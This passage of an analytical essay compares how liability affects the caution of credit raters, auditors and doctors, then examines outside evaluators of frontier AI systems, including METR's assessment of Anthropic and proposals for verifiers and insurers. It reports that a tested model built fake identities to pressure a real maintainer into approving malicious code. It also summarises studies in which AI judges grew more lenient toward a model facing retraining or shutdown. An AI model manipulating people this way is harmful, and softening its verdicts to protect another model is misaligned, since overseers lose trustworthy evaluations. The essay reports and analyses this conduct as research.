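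The caution faded while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was still in force, so the law's permanent provisions don't explain very well why the caution rose and fell. Public attention, or uncertainty about how harsh the new rules would be in practice, explains it better. The same may be true of raters after 2010, but Dimitrov and colleagues did not track their caution beyond May 2012.

Caution can also fade because fear may distort judgement only temporarily. *Once Bitten Once Shy* (2016) argues that auditors involved in a large failure may overestimate the chance of another. Such auditors will give more warnings even if their threshold for giving one stays the same. The paper cites research in which auditors gave more warnings than the facts justified after bad press about a client, or when their offices were near an SEC office. Neither bad press nor a nearby regulator changes the client's finances,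 though the press coverage may contain real news.

Auditors became more cautious again in the next crisis. Geiger, Raghunandan and Riccardi (2014), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, studied stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010. They found that auditors were significantly more likely to warn before a bankruptcy once the crisis had begun, although regulators and the business press had complained that auditors were not giving enough warning. This sample has no surviving companies either, so it is unknown whether false warnings also rose.

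The number of warnings in the whole market also follows the economy. It peaked at 2,853 in the 2008 financial year, when 28.3% of companies received one, then declined to its lowest level in 2020, according to the *2023 Going Concerns Report*. A researcher who compared the years just before 2008 with the years just after would find much the same rise in caution that others attribute to new laws.

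### Patients who cannot sue

Ratings and audits rarely offer a comparison group unaffected by legal threat, but medicine does because of an unusual rule in the American military. Active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. They can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital, and their family members and military retirees can sue in either place.

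| | Treatment on base | Treatment off base |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patients | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family members and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this rule to measure how much extra care doctors give because they fear lawsuits. They compared the care active-duty patients received on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who can always sue, because base hospitals may treat all patients differently than civilian hospitals do. They had records of about 2.5 million hospital stays from 2003 to 2013.

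NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, including X-rays, heart monitoring and scans.

Because patients might still differ in ways that affect where they go for treatment, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of 15 base hospitals, which forced some patients into civilian care. After a closure, active-duty patients nearby received 3 to 4% more treatment relative to other patients, as one would expect if their new doctors feared lawsuits. Leaving out any one hospital didn't change the results.

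But that increase is oddly large. Frakes and Gruber's appendix shows that a closure lowered an active-duty patient's chance of treatment on a base by only about 13 percentage points. If losing immunity raised treatment by 5%, average treatment should have risen by less than 1%. Either the patients who had to move were much more affected than most, or the closures changed their care in some other way.

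Other versions of the analysis gave different estimates. The effect was about 2 to 4% for urgent conditions, which leave less time to choose a hospital. It was 10 to 13% when Frakes and Gruber included patients of all ages and used distance from a base hospital to predict where each would go. All the estimates have the same sign, but 5% is a rough figure, and Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive".

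They found no measurable harm to patients who received less care, but this does not show that the extra care was useless. Only 0.47% of patients died within 90 days, so even under favourable assumptions, a study of this size could not reliably detect a change in deaths of less than about a tenth. Readmissions within 30 days were more common, at 4%, so the study could detect smaller changes in those. A test can also spare a patient months of pain without affecting deaths or readmissions.

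NBER notes two reasons why the results may not apply to other patients. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may gain less financially from ordering an extra test. Service members are also healthier than most people. A scan is less likely to find anything in a healthy 25-year-old than in a sick 70-year-old, so defensive testing might do more good for other patients.

Evidence from civilian emergency departments points the same way but is less convincing. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that hospitals admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. But both rates fell between 2008 and 2017, so they would tend to be correlated even if claims had no effect on admissions.

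*Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) reviews research showing that doctors overestimate their risk of being sued, and that their worries rarely match how strict their state's malpractice law is. A small reduction in liability may therefore do little to change their behaviour, even though complete immunity seems to change it. Katz puts the cost of defensive medicine at about 2.8% of health spending, less than doctors tend to assume.

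Doctors who spend more face fewer malpractice claims, according to Katz. This may be partly because more thorough doctors make fewer mistakes. But extra tests could also protect the doctor in court without helping the patient, because a lawyer can easily ask why a doctor did not order a scan.

Ordering an extra test differs from lowering a rating because the test collects information. The doctor is investigating more thoroughly, as the disciplining hypothesis predicts raters will do under legal threat. The military study found no clear benefit to patients from the extra investigation. Rewarding documented effort may therefore produce a lot of documentation but few better decisions. A rater could similarly waste money by collecting more documents on a company it already understands.

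### Why some evaluators improved and others did not

Raters, auditors and doctors differ in how easily others can see their mistakes, how soon the truth comes out, and how much extra effort can achieve.

| | Raters | Auditors | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | Conspicuous: a default at investment grade | Conspicuous: a bankruptcy without a warning | Often clear to the patient, but hard to separate from bad luck |
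| False warning | Hard to recognise, because a low grade does not predict default within a year | Easier to count, because the client survives the year | Hard to recognise, because a normal test result reassures everyone |
| When the truth emerges | Often after years | Within about a year | From hours to years |
| Whether extra effort helped | Apparently, after 2002 and after 2007 | Apparently, at the largest firms | No measurable benefit in the military study |

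Missed dangers are usually easier to blame on someone than false warnings are, so the increase in caution in every profession is unsurprising. The difference in blame is probably smallest for auditors. A going-concern opinion covers the next year, and a warned client that survives the year can complain that the auditor was wrong. Auditors therefore have a reason to avoid both kinds of error and enough feedback to learn from them. In medicine, an unnecessary scan rarely looks like a mistake, and an insured patient may be glad to have had it.

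Small and large auditors make equally visible mistakes, but only the large ones seem to have improved, so visibility cannot fully explain the difference. Cost matters too, because large firms can spread the expense of specialists and data over more clients than small firms can.

Moody's and S&P have resources like those of the largest auditors, which is a reason to expect them to respond to pressure with better analysis. They are more like doctors in that it is hard to prove they were too cautious. They might therefore improve their analysis and still grade more harshly than they need to. deHaan's results for the years after 2007 fit this.

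The type of threat also differs between these cases. The raters who improved after 2002 and the auditors who improved after Enron faced scandal and the prospect of regulation as well as any threat of lawsuits. Only the military study isolates the fear of being sued, and it found a large increase in testing with no measurable gain in health. One study of mostly young and healthy patients is not enough to conclude that lawsuits make evaluators cautious while other kinds of pressure make them better, but none of these cases shows that the threat of lawsuits alone improved anyone's judgement.

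## Who evaluates advanced AI systems and what they risk by being wrong

Like raters and auditors, outside evaluators of advanced AI systems judge a risk that the public cannot inspect, usually with the cooperation of the company they are judging. But they face far weaker legal pressure. No law in force seems to do for them what section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act did for raters, and most of the penalties under discussion have not been enacted. For now, evaluators mainly risk their reputation if they get a verdict wrong, and annoying a developer could lose them access to its next model.

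### Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

Governments run some evaluators. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models that developers have mostly supplied voluntarily. The European Union's AI Office has more power because the AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither needs developers' money.

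The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. The companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers measure use. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to use external evaluators.

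Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. METR depends on developers operationally because it cannot do this kind of work without their data. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

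Commercial firms have entered the market too. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes established accounting firms that sell "AI audits" and small newcomers that specialise in one technical question or one law. A third group is made up of public bodies and private certifiers with public accreditation. In the EU these include notified bodies, which certify before sale that products meet legal requirements. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess certain high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems and AI in medical devices, but they do not certify the general-purpose models that worry people most.

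| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | Taxpayers | Developer's consent or, for the AI Office, legal power | The government, within any confidentiality terms |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic's consent | METR controls the conclusions, but Anthropic can remove non-public evidence |
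| Accounting firms and specialists | Usually the client | Contract | Depends on the contract |
| Notified bodies | The company that wants the certificate | The company must cooperate to get a certificate | The body must tell the authorities if it refuses or withdraws a certificate |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant evaluators confidential access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, and outsiders may never learn whether a negative finding was softened.

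Unfavourable verdicts do get published, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later in the year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

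METR used that access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, developers and governments may have little time to react to new dangers.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

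Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's version of this index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. The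 credit rating studies had the same problem with their baselines.

METR relied on more than the index, but the public can't see most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

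METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. A bond rater in the same position would choose the grade, but the borrower would decide which of the rater's reasons to publish. The borrower couldn't suppress a bad grade, but investors couldn't tell whether a grade was well supported. Even full disclosure might not have settled how well supported METR's conclusions were, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress ask to see the full report.

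Anthropic had also planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but withdrew midway through that part of the exercise, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

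### What an error would have meant

A factor of 2 was important because of that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for crossing it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

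METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the threshold. The policy also measures the increase against the fastest sustained rate of progress, while METR measures it against the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in those months was 10% slower than the fastest sustained rate, an increase of 1.9 times by METR's measure would be only 1.7 times by the policy's.

If the true figure was 1.3, METR's estimate would have been something like a false warning. Anthropic might have accepted delays or extra safeguards before its policy required them, and other people might have planned for a much faster pace than the real one. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and a naive extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year. Anyone who changed their plans because of that extrapolation would have done so partly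 because of METR's mistake.

If METR had instead reported 1.3 when the true figure was 3, it would have missed a danger. Anthropic could have cited METR's independent evaluation to support treating the threshold as distant, and governments would have thought they had more time than they did.

METR's number was one sign that the threshold was close, and Anthropic gave another. Cotra notes that in a securities filing the same week, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

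It would be hard to show later that METR had been wrong in either direction. A default happens on a known date, but no comparable event reveals the true rate of progress, and a new estimate of 1.4 might only reflect a different method. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An evaluator's reputation therefore depends less on its record than on whether people trust its methods and candour.

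METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Even an evaluator that takes no fee has some reason not to offend a developer its staff may later want to work for.

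### What the law can do to an evaluator today

Someone who lost money because of a wrong verdict would probably have to rely on general law. American courts have long been reluctant to let strangers sue over careless statements that cause only financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue the borrower's auditor for negligence over accounts the auditor had certified. Many courts now allow such claims by a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on its work. An investor who read METR's report online would be unlikely to belong to that group.

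Claims for physical injury have a better chance. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An evaluator that publicly certified an AI system as safe could face a similar claim if the system hurt someone. METR doesn't certify systems as safe, and an estimate published with a wide range and a list of ways it might be wrong would be harder to sue over.

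A developer that sued an evaluator over a harsh assessment would also struggle to win. Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a bad review of its loudspeakers and lost in the Supreme Court in 1984, because it had not proved that the publisher knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Government evaluators in the United States have stronger protection from lawsuits. The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court used that exclusion to reject a claim by a family who had overpaid for a house because of a careless federal appraisal.

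An evaluator probably faces a more immediate legal risk from publishing too much than from being wrong. If METR had published the redacted evidence, it would presumably have broken its agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic would not have needed to show that any of METR's conclusions were wrong.

The testing itself can also do harm. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. If someone had been harmed, they might have had a claim over how the institute ran the test, even if its verdict on the model was accurate.

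### Insurance and the breast-implant certifier

The EU's AI Act comes closer to recognising that evaluators may be liable, because it requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government assumes the liability or carries out the assessments itself. But the Act does not give an injured person a clear right to claim damages from a notified body. National law decides who can sue and what they must prove, so how much a notified body pays for the same mistake, if anything, could depend on the country.

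This has already happened with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Patients could recover little from the manufacturer after it collapsed, so many sued TÜV Rheinland.

One patient's case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records, but must act on evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine when a notified body owes patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed the patient's claim. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held the same notified body liable for negligence over the same manufacturer.

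In 2020 the German court accepted in another case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Still, the certifier could not have known in advance what liability it faced. A notified body for AI would face similar uncertainty, with less established practice to show what a careful assessment involves.

AI evaluators therefore face claims under ordinary contract and injury law. Notified bodies may also lose their authorisation and face whatever claims national courts allow. The insurance duty does not apply to METR or to government institutes. Special licences, an official overseer of AI auditors and liability for inaccurate risk assessments are nearly all still proposals.

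### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, and to make clear how much confidence each audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and are mostly limited to judging a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

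The first level matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Unlike a credit rating, the scale would show readers how thorough the assessment was.

Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An audit would expire when its assumptions no longer held, because a verdict on an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

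Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. They also propose "safe harbors", which are legal protections for auditing and safety research carried out in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protections should not leave anyone harmed with nobody liable. This combination would penalise auditors for poor work rather than for every wrong verdict, but someone would have to decide what counts as good work while the methods are still changing.

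Langenbucher also prefers governance to heavy liability, arguing that the strict liability some scholars favour for financial gatekeepers does not transfer well to AI, where the rules are still changing. *AI Gatekeepers* instead proposes requiring accreditation and independence, publishing testing methods in aggregate, and giving each client a compact certificate or score. Companies would also need something like an audit committee that can translate between lawyers and engineers.

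### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have governments license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against safety goals that the state sets. The hope is that specialists can keep up with the technology better than legislators can. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, described where these proposals stood at the end of July 2026:

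| Place | Measure | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House that month |
| Connecticut | A pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California | SB 813 would have shielded developers from injury lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards | Failed |
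| Virginia | A state commission is to study the idea | Study ordered |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

As Weil describes them, these measures mostly change developers' liability, not verifiers'. A verifier's main risk would be losing its licence for being too lenient. Weil doubts that this threat would be enough, because developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, as borrowers choose and pay raters. To catch lenient verdicts, a government would need the expertise it had hoped to hire from outside.

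### Insurers in place of verifiers

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess the risk. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. It could hire the same experts a verifier would, set conditions for coverage and monitor the developer throughout the policy.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the manufacturers' customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. An AI system may harm people who never chose to use it, so customers have less reason to demand rigorous testing.

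The lack of past losses makes AI risks harder to insure, though insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a long record of accidents. Weil expects insurers to charge more when they have little evidence about a risk, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to evaluate.

However, competition may be slow to correct mistakes about rare losses. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year of an AI accident that would cost $10 billion. An accurate insurer needs to charge at least $50 million a year. A rival that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 can offer the same cover for $10 million, and has a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim. For most of that time, it would look like the better judge of risk, and it might take most of the business.

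Weil concedes that insurance cannot handle the most extreme risks. An insurer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions of dollars, so it has no more at stake in such a case than a paid auditor does. For losses above what insurers can cover, Weil suggests that all the leading developers share the cost, as American nuclear operators do, or that the government provide a backstop. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses.

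Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. This is the closest of these proposals to what Congress did to rating agencies in 2010. But Weil does not explain how a court would recognise a false estimate of something that has never happened.

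## Whether penalties would make AI evaluators over-warn

Strict liability would make an evaluator pay for harm from a system it had cleared, even if it had done its work carefully. Langenbucher warns that risk-averse gatekeepers might monitor too broadly and "recommend overcompliance". A developer might then delay a release or add safeguards when the risk didn't justify it. Dimitrov and colleagues describe much the same response among credit rating agencies after 2010.

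The support for this prediction is theoretical. Langenbucher cites two articles from the 1980s in which Kraakman discussed how liability could lead auditors to push clients into spending too much on compliance. She also names Eckstein and Shapira (2024) as critics of the idea. The prediction would be hard to test on AI evaluators because no law in force seems to impose this kind of liability on them. It therefore depends on how closely AI evaluators resemble credit raters.

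### Where the analogy holds

Suppose an evaluator clears a system that later helps someone attack a hospital's computers. The victims can show what they lost and when, and they can quote the favourable report. If the evaluator had warned about the system instead, the developer might have retrained it or restricted who could use it, and nobody would have learned what the original version would have done. With a bond rated BB+, investors can at least see whether it keeps paying. False warnings about AI systems are therefore probably even harder to prove than false warnings about bonds.

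Evaluators may also be harder to blame for missed dangers, since the developer may have changed the system after the tests. But Langenbucher expects the public to blame evaluators for more than they checked. People tend to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even if the evaluator had only enough access to answer one question, such as whether the system is biased.

AI systems are also expensive to investigate. After the Dodd-Frank Act, bond prices reacted more strongly to downgrades of simple companies but not of complex ones, and a leading AI developer is more like a complex company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine model internals, training processes, governance records and the company's use of computing power, and to interview staff. An evaluator without this access can't improve its judgement much by spending more, so it has few ways to protect itself other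 than warning more.

The law's vagueness gives weaker support to the prediction. Langenbucher notes that "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning in AI, whereas auditors know what "going concern" means. An evaluator that can't predict what a court will consider careful has good reason to follow whatever procedure is easiest to document. Raters seem to have done something similar when they relied more on published accounts. But an evaluator can use detailed records to defend a clearance as well as a warning, so vague standards are more likely to make evaluations mechanical than harsh.

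### Pressure towards leniency

Under most proposals for private verifiers, AI developers would choose and pay the firms that judge them. Borrowers also choose and pay raters, and corporate ratings still seem to have become stricter after 2010. But a rater could afford to lose almost any one corporate borrower. AI evaluators would have fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and an evaluator with five such clients might lose a fifth of its income by offending one. The market for mortgage securities before 2008 is a closer comparison, because a few banks had similar power over raters.

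New firms may have even more reason to be lenient. Langenbucher argues that a start-up has little reputation to lose and may find it rational to attract clients with favourable verdicts. It also has little money to lose. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets would lose $1 million by offending a client with a false warning and face a $1 billion claim if it missed a danger. It can't pay more than it has, so a missed danger would cost it five times as much as a false warning, not 1,000 times. By the threshold rule, it should clear any system with less than a 17% chance of causing the harm. If it had to pay the full claim, it should clear only systems with less than a 0.1% chance.

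A developer is also better placed than most borrowers to fight a false warning. It has its own experts and test results, and a delayed release gives it a strong reason to use them in public. The public might sympathise. In *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy (2024) report six experiments with 3,484 American adults. People judging policies that punish or reward were more willing to accept mistakes before they happened than afterwards. Support for strict testing might likewise weaken once a useful product was held back for no good reason, although people may sympathise less with a company than with a wrongly punished person.

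Whether evaluators would over-warn therefore depends a good deal on who hires them. The same penalty could make a government body or a donor-funded group too cautious but leave a commercial firm still too lenient.

### Avoiding a verdict altogether

The rating agencies' refusal in 2010 to be named as experts shows that evaluators can avoid liability in ways other than warning more. An AI evaluator could withdraw from risky work, agree to answer only a narrow question, or add so many disclaimers that its report commits it to very little.

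Adding the option to give no verdict to the threshold rule could alter the effect of a penalty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let AI models diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer the decision for a fixed penalty. Suppose an evaluator has the same three options and loses 1 point for a false warning, 4 for a missed danger, and 0.5 for giving no verdict. It does best to clear systems with a risk below 12.5%, warn about those above 50%, and give no verdict on the rest.

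If the law raises the penalty for a missed danger to 20, the evaluator should clear only systems with a risk below 2.5% and should still warn only when the risk is above 50%. The higher penalty turns some clearances into refusals but produces no extra warnings. If the evaluator could not refuse, it would lower its warning threshold from 20% to about 5%.

Refusals would be informative if everyone knew about them, but a developer can hide them by publishing only completed evaluations. An evaluator may also avoid formally refusing by narrowing its question. Readers of a report that found no bias, for example, would learn nothing about cyberattacks. A researcher who counted only false warnings could conclude that the penalty had done no damage, even though the public now knew less.

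A law could require a verdict on a fixed set of questions, but it couldn't easily force private evaluators to stay in business. Higher fees might keep them in the market. But Langenbucher describes research on gatekeepers who can't tell honest clients from deceptive ones and so charge everyone for the average risk. Careful developers would then overpay, and where evaluation is voluntary, some might skip it.

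### When more warnings are worth having

Suppose evaluators test 100 AI systems, 2 of which are dangerous, and score them the way the rater scored its 1,000 borrowers, with the two bell curves again centred on 0 and 2. The table shows the average results if evaluators warn about every system that scores above a cut-off of 2, and if they lower the cut-off to 1.

| | Cut-off at 2 | Cut-off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
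| Dangerous systems caught, of 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| False warnings, of 98 safe systems | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 31% | 10% |

The lower cut-off catches about 0.7 more dangerous systems but produces about 13 more false warnings. It is better if a missed danger does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false warning. If a needless delay costs $50 million, the missed danger would have to cost about $1 billion. A serious cyberattack could easily cost that much, so evaluators whose warnings were false nine times out of ten might still be serving the public well.

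However, this assumes that people act on the warnings. If developers and governments ignored 41% of warnings at random with the cut-off at 1, they would stop no more of the dangerous systems than if they heeded every warning with the cut-off at 2, and they would delay more of the safe ones. If a missed danger is 50 times as harmful as a false warning, the lower cut-off does more good only if people heed at least 70% of its warnings.

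It is unclear how quickly people would stop listening to an evaluator that over-warns. A laboratory experiment in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) measured how much people would pay for warnings of different quality. When the danger was rare, people didn't reduce their offers enough as the cost of false warnings rose. They also overvalued inaccurate warnings in general. If users of AI evaluations behave the same way, they may keep listening to an over-cautious evaluator for some time. They may also keep paying it, so the market would do little to correct its caution.

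People who pay for warnings may still stop acting on them after repeated false alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem among people who review the actions of AI agents. It finds that sending every action to the reviewers looks best when misses are very harmful, but it assumes that reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows.

### Experiments with automated evaluators

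No published experiment seems to have tested human evaluators of AI systems under unequal penalties for different kinds of error. But researchers have told AI models that one kind of error is worse and watched how their judgements changed. These experiments are directly relevant because developers and researchers increasingly use AI models to judge other models.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI model configurations 1,248 variants of medical cases. They asked each one for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether to refer the patient. They then repeated the referral question, this time stating how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, from a hundredth as bad to 100 times as bad.

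The more capable models generally moved their thresholds in the right direction. When the penalty for misses was higher, they caught more emergencies, mostly at the expense of more unnecessary referrals, as the threshold rule predicts. Some models barely adjusted to the penalties when the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic's models adjusted less than the stated penalties implied they should.

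Stating how bad each type of error was sometimes improved decisions as well as moving the threshold. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini correctly referred roughly 50% more of the clear emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Its earlier decisions may have been inconsistent. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly used this model, also caught fewer emergencies than the model's probability estimates would have allowed. Stating priorities clearly could therefore help an evaluator that applies its threshold inconsistently.

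The experiment shows that a capable evaluator can become more cautious without learning anything new. It can't show whether penalties make evaluators investigate harder, because the models gave their probability estimates without hearing about the costs and lost nothing when they were wrong. A rater or a testing firm with a budget might respond to penalties by investigating more as well.

However, in the study that allowed models to defer, Yamin and colleagues found that every model they tested had trouble describing the trade-off implied by its own decisions, or adopting one on request. The wording of the costs also matters. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) tried three phrasings, and with one of them, raising the cost of a missed case moved Llama-3.1-70B's judgements slightly in the wrong direction on average.

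Unequal costs can also distort the risk estimate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for probabilities in 20 subject areas, first without stated costs and then with them, using the same evidence. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their estimates shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Further training reduced this excess to between 2 and 12 points. The results show that an evaluator's threshold and its estimate of the risk may not stay separate, but the measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show that the models became more alarmed.

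In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges tended to become more lenient when told that their scores would affect the model that wrote the answers. Three AI models judged 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In one version, they were told that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, in another that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and in a third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people. The judges tended to be more lenient even in the third version, although the prospect of a wide release should have made them stricter.

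In the most striking case, the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues report much smaller average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results imply even smaller averages, all below 3 points and one about 0.3. On one benchmark, two of the judges became slightly stricter when told about a possible release.

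This is some evidence that automated judges may be more lenient toward a system when they know how a bad verdict would affect it. It does not test how evaluators respond to penalties of their own, such as the lawsuits a rating firm might fear. The judges were told that their verdict might lead to another model being taken out of use, and all the consequences fell on that model.

### Punishing careless work instead of wrong answers

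One remedy for over-warning is to make evaluators liable only for carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends this rule, known as negligence, over strict liability for AI developers, partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. A similar argument applies to evaluators, because the public loses those benefits when a false warning holds back a useful system.

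The history of credit ratings gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. Section 933(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the provision most likely to have made corporate raters cautious, already concerns careless investigation rather than error. Even when liability depends only on the quality of the work, investors usually sue after a loss, so courts examine the work behind missed dangers far more often than the work behind false warnings.

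An overseer could correct this by inspecting a random sample of evaluations, regardless of their verdicts or what happened afterwards. It would then be as likely to find a careless warning as a careless clearance. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this, although they worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. Inspectors can more easily check that a test took place than judge whether it was the right one.

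Ramakrishnan also argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. That could weaken outside evaluation even if evaluators faced no liability. A report that identifies a danger could help someone sue the developer later, so the developer has a reason to give evaluators only limited access. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or neutral outside experts, should have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

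### Keeping score of both errors

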